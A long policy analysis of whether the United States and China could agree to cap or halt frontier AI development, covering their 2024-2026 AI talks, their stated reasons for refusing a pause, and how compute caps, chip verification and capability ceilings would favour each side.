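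The production figures favor the first case until at least 2028, but the record of the models favors it less, since Chinese models still trail by only months after four years of controls. America's advantage in chips may yet produce a larger lead, but so far it has mostly preserved a small one. A US official who assumed that racing would bring 0.7 of the influence would be relying on the lead growing, which has only just begun, if it has begun at all.

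Future American policy is uncertain too. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favored selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports Trump's suggestion that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Sales on that schedule would give China more compute but keep it a generation or more behind. Bargaining theory treats each state as a single actor with settled preferences, which does not describe the American government on chips.

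Beijing's diplomacy is consistent with a state worried about time, though it has asked for relief from export controls rather than for a halt. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that at the May 2026 summit Xi was trying to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. After Shenzhen, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". In Powell's terms, relief from controls would slow the shift in power, so Beijing could get much of what a halt offers without stopping its own AI development.

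### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The Chinese government said the two sides had discussed AI's risks and ways to govern it, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the talks produced no decisions or joint statement.

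The delegations had treated the meeting differently. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which saw the talks as a specialized channel for managing the risks of a technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, by the American policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), argues that the new talks need technical experts beside the senior officials because the Geneva meeting stalled. It also recommends keeping export controls out of the talks, which would make agreement on technical risks easier but remove the subject Beijing cares about most.

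In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026), the two countries had held no direct talks on AI safety for two years when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. Describing the purpose of the new talks, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The aim of promoting development is hard to reconcile with a halt.

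The talks then moved to the two countries' lead trade negotiators, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. They held a first session on AI during consultations in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Because the same officials discuss AI risk and tariffs, they could in principle exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

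Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the two governments published. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, to meet again in November. Both governments also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the two sides had agreed on the name "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

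Neither passage mentions a limit on development. Even the incident channel was vague. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use. Trump had lowered expectations before the summit. In Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he says he wants to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China takes the same position. Xi spoke more cautiously of keeping AI under human control.

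Bessent set out the American view of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. The testing he described would make it easier to learn what a model can do, but would not oblige anyone to stop building one.

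Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington announced its remote-access rule over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and said competition between the two countries would not affect it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

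Trump went further on November 20, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen the day before, he had opposed global regulation of AI. The positions are compatible because two countries can set joint limits without accepting global ones, but the promise of guardrails is too vague to count as support for a halt.

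### The reasons they give for refusing to slow down

Bessent gave the clearest American reason for not pausing when he said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese cooperation could change the American position if Bessent meant what he said, but would change nothing if the remark was only a convenient argument.

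The reason a government refuses a halt affects which terms both states would accept. A government that expects the other side to cheat might sign a halt that inspectors could verify, but one that refuses because it expects to win the race would want better terms even from a rival it trusted completely.

Bessent's other statements suggest that he has both reasons. After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the same September day as his remark about a pause, he warned that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Someone who believes this gives influence heavy weight and would accept a halt near parity only if racing looked very dangerous. His warnings may also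 have had a domestic purpose, since the newspaper linked them to Americans who object to data centers near their homes.

Beijing has stated its conditions less directly. Just before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that the two countries should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies equally. Many observers took the post as a signal of China's terms, according to the Center for American Progress.

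The distinction between security and competition is meant to exclude rules that would preserve an American lead in the name of safety. Beijing could, for example, accept shared limits on models that help people make biological weapons and still refuse a general limit on training. The Center thinks the demand for equal rules is easier to meet than it sounds. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028, and state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI.

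In September Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its development. He argued that this would require the United States and China to cooperate, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power. According to ChinaTechNews, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering designed to give America the advantage. Trump called fears that AI threatens human survival a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage.

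Each accusation makes sense if the two sides had different halts in mind. Trump feared that stopping models near parity would take away America's chance to use its chips. Beijing feared that an agreement would also hold China's chip supply at its current level and lock in its disadvantage. Amodei wanted both to slow development and to keep China from dominance, so Chinese officials had some reason to expect such terms.

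Chinese scholars who favor cooperation do not propose a halt either. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, argues that AI safety serves both countries and that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She proposes more expert dialogue, channels for reporting incidents and joint work on testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers", but expects distrust and the difficulty of verification to limit what they can do on military matters. According to a later commentary from the same center, China has set out no clear public agenda for the talks, which leaves the United States to shape them.

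Beijing may still have a selfish reason to want slower development. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party believes it has its own AI companies under control but fears that an American company, under pressure from competitors and investors, will release a dangerous model. A rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. If Beijing sees the danger this way, it would accept a smaller share of influence in exchange for stopping American companies, and the bargaining range would be wider than its public statements imply. The Center offers little direct evidence for this, apart from Xi's repeated calls for human control over AI.

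### Would Beijing gain by slowing everyone else?

Some American critics think China would welcome an agreement because it intends to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. They add that China knows it is behind in both models and hardware, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

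If both countries obeyed a halt, neither could improve its models, and the gap between them would stay as it was at signing. A halt would help China catch up only if China cheated or the agreement left out something it could keep improving, most obviously chipmaking. If the halt covered only models, China could spend those years expanding its chip industry and end with a much smaller compute gap.

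In the invented example, how much the fear of cheating should matter depends on how risky racing is. Suppose the two countries agree on an American share of 0.7, but Washington expects to end up with only 0.5 if China cheats. If the risk from racing is 15%, the United States needs an expected share of at least 0.65, so it would sign only if it put the chance of cheating below about 26%. If the risk is 40%, it would sign even if it were certain China would cheat, because 0.5 is above its minimum of 0.38. (This ignores the extra danger from secret Chinese work, which would make Washington stricter in both cases.) Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore strongest for someone who thinks racing is fairly safe.

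China's behavior in 2026 only partly supports the critics' theory. A government that expected to gain from any slowdown would have welcomed Amodei's proposal, but China's leaders attacked it. Beijing has shown more interest in international rules made through the United Nations or the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched. Such rules could slow the leading American companies through tests and delays without locking in China's chip shortage. This fits a narrower version of the critics' argument, in which Beijing favors rules that burden the leader more than the follower.

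## What would a cap on training compute do to each side?

How much a cap on training compute would constrain each country depends on where negotiators set it, and the published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI development through chips, four of which specify a limit on the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and his colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27.

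Most of the plans also have a second, lower limit, above which a run must be licensed or monitored. Some also limit how many FLOP a cluster can perform each second.

| Plan | Bans runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans speeds above | Licenses or monitors speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
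| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The 10^25 figure is the least certain. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it as a threshold that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban. But Koopmanschap worked on that paper and on a later one, which lists the figure as a ban.

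Scher and colleagues would also limit post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP for models that exist when the agreement begins. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these. Without this limit, a company could keep improving one of these models. People could still use the old models as they are, so each country would keep its best one.

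### One limit for two unequal countries

An H100 working for a week performs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 1,670 H100-weeks, and a run of 10^27 takes 1.67 million. (This uses the chip's full rated speed. Scher and colleagues arrive at the same rate by assuming that the chips work with less precise numbers, which doubles their speed, and reach half of that in practice.)

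The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach each limit. It includes Huawei's data center at Horinger and the much larger Colossus 2.

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 17 weeks | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 17 weeks | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Horinger (81,000) | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 21 weeks |
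| Colossus 2 (1.16 million) | 15 minutes | 2.4 hours | 10 days |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, neither country would have an advantage in the training it allows. Horinger could finish the largest permitted run in an afternoon and Colossus 2 in 15 minutes, but finishing sooner would not make the model better. The same is nearly true of a cap of 10^25. American companies could no longer use their chips to train bigger models than Chinese companies can train, so Washington would give up more than Beijing. Scher and colleagues accept this and list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

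A limit of 10^27 operations would restrict America first. Colossus 2 could reach it in ten days and, without the limit, could complete a run ten times as large in a little over three months. China's Horinger site would need 21 weeks to reach the limit. China may have bigger sites, and all the chips in the country, about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could reach it in six days if one company controlled them and could link them together. No company can do this, so the size of the largest cluster matters more than the national total.

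The higher limit, 10^27 FLOP, also leaves the follower more room to grow than the leader has. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4 at half of that limit and Qwen3-Max at less than a sixtieth of it. An American company could roughly double its largest training run from 2025, while Alibaba could increase its own more than sixtyfold. Both countries would go on building stronger models for some time, so this limit would not halt development at first. It would hold back the leader while the follower caught up. A government that expects to win the race might therefore dislike the looser limit almost as much as the strict one.

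The speed limits would have a larger effect than the limit on total FLOP. At Miotti's maximum speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, so hardly anyone would attempt one. In six months, a cluster running at that speed could do about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is between the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4. At Aguirre's maximum speed, the full 10^27 would take 116 days. Horinger is already slow enough to comply with Aguirre's limit, but the owners of Colossus 2 would have to split it into at least 12 parts. These figures assume that both plans count FLOP as Scher and colleagues do. The United States would lose the advantage of having the largest clusters, though it would still have many more clusters than China.

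### What a limit on training leaves free

Scher and colleagues would let everyone keep running existing models, and running models is where the compute gap would matter most during a halt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, nearly as much as the total inside China. It used about half for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users. If a halt ended most of the research and training, OpenAI could move up to 850,000 H100-equivalents to inference and answer almost twice as many requests.

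China would have less computing power to move from training to inference. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies need at least 431,000 H100-equivalents for running models and about 128,000 for training, so moving all the training chips to inference would add about 30% to inference capacity. These estimates are rough because they depend heavily on a guess about how much of the time Chinese chips sit idle.

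America's sevenfold advantage in chips would give it a similar advantage in the number of customers it could serve and agents it could run. China's H20s, which suit inference, would narrow the difference somewhat.

More chips can also produce better answers from the same model. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps and tends to do better when it can take more of them. A company can also have many copies attempt the same problem and keep the best result. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that models might reach dangerous levels of ability this way without further training, so inspectors would have to monitor inference as well. The paper adds that this may be possible only on large clusters if it takes a great deal of compute, and inspectors would already be watching those.

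If a freeze covered only training, American companies could give their models more time on each problem than Chinese companies could. With the two sides' models frozen a few months apart, this might become the main way the compute gap led to a gap in ability. Monitoring would not prevent it unless the agreement also limited how long a model may work on a problem.

### A limit on chips instead

A cap on each country's total chips would restrict inference and experiments as well as training. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a cap for China alone. In a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, he suggested using export policy to hold China's total compute to 10% of America's. He worried that China could build up a large total from chips that were each too weak for the export rules to cover.

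ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* plays down this worry. To train leading models on many weaker chips, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American laboratory does, and they compete with one another too fiercely for that. This is a good objection for training but a weaker one for inference, because chips scattered among ten companies can serve users about as well as chips in one place.

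On Epoch AI's figures, China already has about 14% as much compute as the United States, so a 10% cap would block further Chinese imports until the American stock grew. An equal cap set at China's present level would be just as one-sided in the other direction, because the United States would have to switch off about six in every seven of its chips. A limit on training runs is easier to negotiate than either, because both countries can accept the same number without switching off any chips, whereas they would have to bargain over unequal limits on chips.

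Scher and colleagues would let countries keep making and buying AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared data center. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of every member of an executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China. Beijing could therefore expect to buy American chips more easily than it does now, but Washington could keep blocking the machines that China needs to make its own chips.

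### Why a fixed limit gets looser

Algorithmic progress loosens a limit on FLOP every year, even if nobody changes or breaks it. If progress divides the compute needed by g each year, then after t years a run at the limit L will produce a model that would have taken

L × g^t

If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a run of C FLOP after t years can do what would have taken C × g^t FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues put g at 3, but Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The strictest limit in the four plans is 10^24 FLOP, and the loosest ones are 10^27. At the lower rate, a run at the strictest limit could match today's 10^27 FLOP runs after 6.3 years. At the higher rate, it would take 20 months.

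The next table applies the formula to models from 2024 and 2025. It shows, for three rates of progress, how many years after a model's release a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could match it. The compute estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Compute as a multiple of 10^24 FLOP | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
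| Qwen3-Max | 15 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 500 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Progress would also shrink the clusters that inspectors need to find. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After two and a half years of threefold annual progress, or eight months of sixtyfold annual progress, a single H100 could do the same job in the same time. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

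One remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly review the limit using a broad set of tests. When a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, the panel would reduce the limit accordingly. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's FLOP threshold without going back to the full Parliament.

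Lowering the limit is politically harder in an agreement between two rivals. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto that approval, so a country that was gaining from the looser limit could let the stricter one expire.

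Their other remedy is the ban on research into training methods. The technical body would keep a list of approved methods. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both countries would read the training code to check that it used only those methods. An unapproved method would be evidence of banned research.

The ban is easier to enforce because few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, so governments could interview them and track where they work. Barnett thinks a secret program would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. Barnett considers some restrictions necessary if a halt is to last more than a few months.

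AI agents could make the research ban much less effective. If existing models can do the research, governments could interview every human researcher and still miss most of the work. The agreement permits running agents, because that is inference. America has more chips than China, so it would be better placed to get around the ban, whether or not its government intended to.

The inspections also have a drawback for America, because a Chinese inspector would see how American companies train their models. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they read. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. American companies would have more to lose, since they are probably ahead in unpublished methods.

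Distributed training, which spreads one training run across clusters in different places connected by ordinary network links, is a separate threat to the limit. A hundred buildings with 16 H100s each, few enough to go unmonitored, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. They would lose some, but leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Scher and colleagues treat chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but it would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests several countermeasures, such as a stricter limit on the memory of small clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a competent government might evade them.

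Better distributed training would probably help China more than America, at least for large runs. Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger, but America's total stock of compute is only about seven times China's. If Chinese companies could train one model across several smaller sites, they could partly make up for their lack of giant clusters. Better distributed training would also make speed limits on single clusters much less useful.

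### Which country gains as the limit loosens?

Barnett treats a loosening limit as a danger to the whole agreement and does not ask which country would benefit. There is a reasonable case for either country.

The argument that a cap would favor China is that better methods make chips less important. If both countries may train only up to 10^24 FLOP, and the best legal model improves every year, both will improve at about the same rate as long as they have the same methods. The country that is behind can usually benefit from the other's discoveries. American models from before the agreement will lose their value as legal models catch up with them. Those older models are the part of America's lead that depended most on chips, since the largest known American training runs used several times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones.

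The argument that a cap would favor America depends on who makes the discoveries and whether they spread. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and America has more chips for that. Much of what American companies learn now reaches China through published papers, people and distillation. A research ban would stop anyone from openly publishing banned methods, so a company or government that kept working in secret could keep its findings to itself for longer than it can today.

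Which argument is stronger depends on the level of the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Horinger alone could run about seven full-sized training runs a day, or nearly 700 trials at 10^22 FLOP, a size that needs no approval. Few research teams have that many ideas worth testing. Chips would no longer be scarce in China, and its large supply of researchers would count for more. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, one full-sized run would occupy Horinger for five months, so America's extra chips would let its companies test many more ideas at full size.

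A loosening limit would therefore probably favor China if the limit is low and people do most of the research. It would favor America if the limit is high, or if agents take over the research and each country's chip supply determines how many it can run. Washington might reasonably expect the limit to favor America, since American companies already use AI to speed up development. But that depends on agents making discoveries that China cannot quickly copy, and the small gap between the two countries' models is some evidence that China copies quickly.

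### Finding and counting the chips

A limit on training works only if each country can be sure that the other has no hidden cluster large enough to break it. One illegal run could be enough to defeat the limit. A company may need tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but a few chips can run it afterward. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk, so the owner of a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

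Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: keeping declared chips from illegal use, tracking new chips and finding undeclared chips. They think the first two are manageable. Inspectors can visit declared sites and, in the worst case, cut the power. New chips are traceable because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

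Undeclared chips are the weakest point, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than ten megawatts, about 10,000 H100s, largely because a row of cooling towers beside a small building looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their threshold of 10,000 rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government is hiding its chips, they don't think inspectors could confidently rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000.

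A high limit is much easier to police than a low one. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and one of 10,000 could match the compute used for GPT-5 in 11 weeks. The larger cluster would have to run for more than three years to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP. But a cluster too small for satellites to find could, within days, break a limit low enough to restrict both countries equally.

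Intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers would have to make up the difference. It is easier to trace who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is almost enough for another Colossus 2.

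Counting chips would expose different things in each country, and in China it would expose the smuggled stock. An accurate declaration would amount to admitting large-scale smuggling, and could help American prosecutors find the people who sold the chips. Beijing may not know the total itself. If it found and honestly declared 300,000 smuggled chips while American analysts believed Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000, Washington would suspect it of hiding the other 360,000, enough to fill four sites like Horinger. Beijing would need an amnesty for its smugglers and buyers. That might be an awkward concession for Washington, but an accurate count would be worth much more.

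American chips are easier to find than Chinese chips but harder to count closely enough to reassure Beijing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most of it is in large, well-known data centers. But 1% of the compute in the United States is more than 140,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as much as Horinger, one of China's major sites. An inspection that accounted for 99% of American chips could therefore miss a cluster larger than Horinger. Cheating with a small share of American chips would provide as much compute as cheating with a much larger share of Chinese chips.

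The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each state responsible for the chips on its own territory, so Malaysia, not China, would declare ByteDance's cluster in Johor. A count limited to the United States and China would miss Chinese companies' chips abroad, which make up about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks those companies can use.

Military sites may be the hardest to inspect. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to let a rival into them, even if no large cluster is there. Satellite images, electricity data and sales records could partly replace visits. He points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors mainly had to count missiles and warheads. An inspector of AI chips also has to learn what the chips are computing, which could itself be secret at a military site.

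If neither side trusted the monitoring, both would have to fall back on switching off their chips and letting the other's inspectors confirm it. America would bear most of the losses, because it has more chips to switch off and its companies earn far more from running models. Chinese negotiators could therefore gain leverage by citing doubts about the monitoring and demanding a shutdown.

The prospect of a deal would also encourage both governments to prepare for it. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and keep them out of the count. A year of negotiations would leave plenty of time for this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged alternative to a single 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared sites. It would start with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents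 and move on to smaller ones, but they recognize that this would give cheats more time to hide chips.

Companies could also hurry to train one last large model before the limit applied. In the final hundred days, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 10^28 FLOP, while Horinger could complete one of about 7 × 10^26. The draft would let people keep using the resulting models. Washington would therefore have a reason to prolong the end of the talks, and Beijing would have a reason to ask for a limit that applied from the day the talks began.

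## What would a limit on model capability do to each side?

A limit on capability could end the American lead in models or preserve it, depending on where each country has to stop. Under a common ceiling, no model in either country may pass a set level, and a country below that level may keep improving its models until it gets there. Under a freeze in place, each country stops at the level it has reached when the agreement begins. Rushing to train one last large model before the deadline would bring the largest gain under a freeze in place, because the gain would last as long as the agreement, while under a common ceiling the other country could catch up.

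### A follower six months behind

Suppose that on the day of signing, the best Chinese model matches the best American model from six months earlier. A freeze in place would keep both countries at those levels. Three years later, American companies would still have the better models, by the same margin.

The size of that margin would depend on the signing date, since the American lead varied considerably during 2025 alone. A freeze signed just after a large American release would preserve a wider gap than one signed just after a strong Chinese release, so the two governments would want different dates.

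With a common ceiling at the American level, American companies would stop and Chinese companies would carry on. They would probably need more than six months to draw level, because much of a follower's speed comes from copying the leader. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures ability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. On that scale a follower's progress in a month is

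own research + 0.106 × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term represents diffusion, in which the follower learns from the leader and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower always has something new to learn while the leader keeps advancing, but once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower gains less from copying. In Gan's example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

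The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Gan then worked out how much diffusion the 12 months implied. The example also starts from a more advanced stage of AI than today's.

The equation is more useful for showing how much secrecy matters. With the same numbers but no diffusion, the climb to the ceiling would take about 20 months, and with twice the original diffusion it would take about nine. A common ceiling would therefore end the American lead slowly if companies kept their methods secret, and quickly if the agreement made them publish.

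The most detailed proposal for a common ceiling is "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Under this plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and move nearly all their AI chips into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. They raise the ceiling together until 2035, then pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models for safety research before restarting in 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's principles, which include publishing the training methods of leading companies and letting companies in several countries reach similar levels, so Plan A would deliberately end the American lead in models.

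A limit set above the capability of any existing model would favor the United States at first, because American companies would reach it before Chinese ones and would be the only ones with models at that level for some months. Plan A reduces this advantage by making the permitted models available to everyone in the world.

### Which version each government would want

Washington should prefer a freeze in place, and Beijing should prefer a common ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, says China might agree partly because it fears losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

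The choice between freezing both countries where they stand and setting a common ceiling could decide whether they reach an agreement. In the invented example from earlier, a freeze left the United States a 0.55 share of influence. Suppose a common ceiling would leave it 0.50, because the models would become equal. If a race carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, Washington would insist on at least 0.54, so it would sign a freeze but refuse a ceiling. Beijing would accept either. At 15% risk Washington would refuse both, and at 40% it would accept both.

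Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's basic problem is that the two sides disagree about who should end up ahead, which better inspection cannot fix. Plan A offers China the leader's algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the front, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

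The objection is strong as far as models go, but America's lead in models is probably a smaller advantage than its lead in compute. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence and that a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. If that is right, Washington could give up its lead in models and still have seven times as many chips as China to run equally good models. Washington would therefore lose less from a common limit than Friedman's account implies, and Beijing would gain less.

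Beijing might also see no need for a tie. A critical essay on the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and much else. Its author doubts that a confident, rising country would accept foreign auditors in its data centers to avoid a danger it may not recognize. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind usually does.

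Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that exposes their research and constrains their military. This weakens the case that China would welcome Plan A, with its published methods and foreign auditors. It is a weaker objection to a ceiling alone.

### What chips would still do

Neither version limits chips. If additions in 2026 match the production figures, America's stock will grow from about seven times China's to about 8.5 times, and the difference between them will more than double, from 12 million H100-equivalents to 27 million. A halt might slow these purchases, since companies buy many of their chips to develop new models, but it would not stop them, because companies also need chips to serve customers.

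As under a cap on training, the country with more chips could run more copies of its best permitted model, or let each copy work for longer. A limit on ability has to deal with this in a way that a limit on training does not, because the same model may be above the line or below it depending on how much compute the testers allow it. Suppose that the rules permit models that solve at most half of a set of hard problems. A company makes four attempts at each problem and keeps any correct answer. If the attempts are independent and the company can recognize a correct answer, its success rate is

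1 − 0.5^4 = 94%

If testers allow the model only one attempt, it is legal, and a company with enough chips can get performance far beyond the limit from it. If they test it with as much compute as its owner could use, an American company might have to withdraw a model that a Chinese company could keep. Negotiators arguing over how long a test should last would again be arguing about chips.

Restarting also favors the country with more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a laboratory's compute keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory makes up some of the lost time afterward. The United States would restart with more chips after either a freeze in place or a common ceiling, but it would have better models only after the freeze.

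Plan A predicts that AI at the level of top experts would make economies grow extremely fast. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would have grown about nine times as much as China's after ten years, enough to start a new arms race. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. If the agreement breaks down, each side could destroy the chips the other has added since the deal began, either with a switch or because American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, close to the rival.

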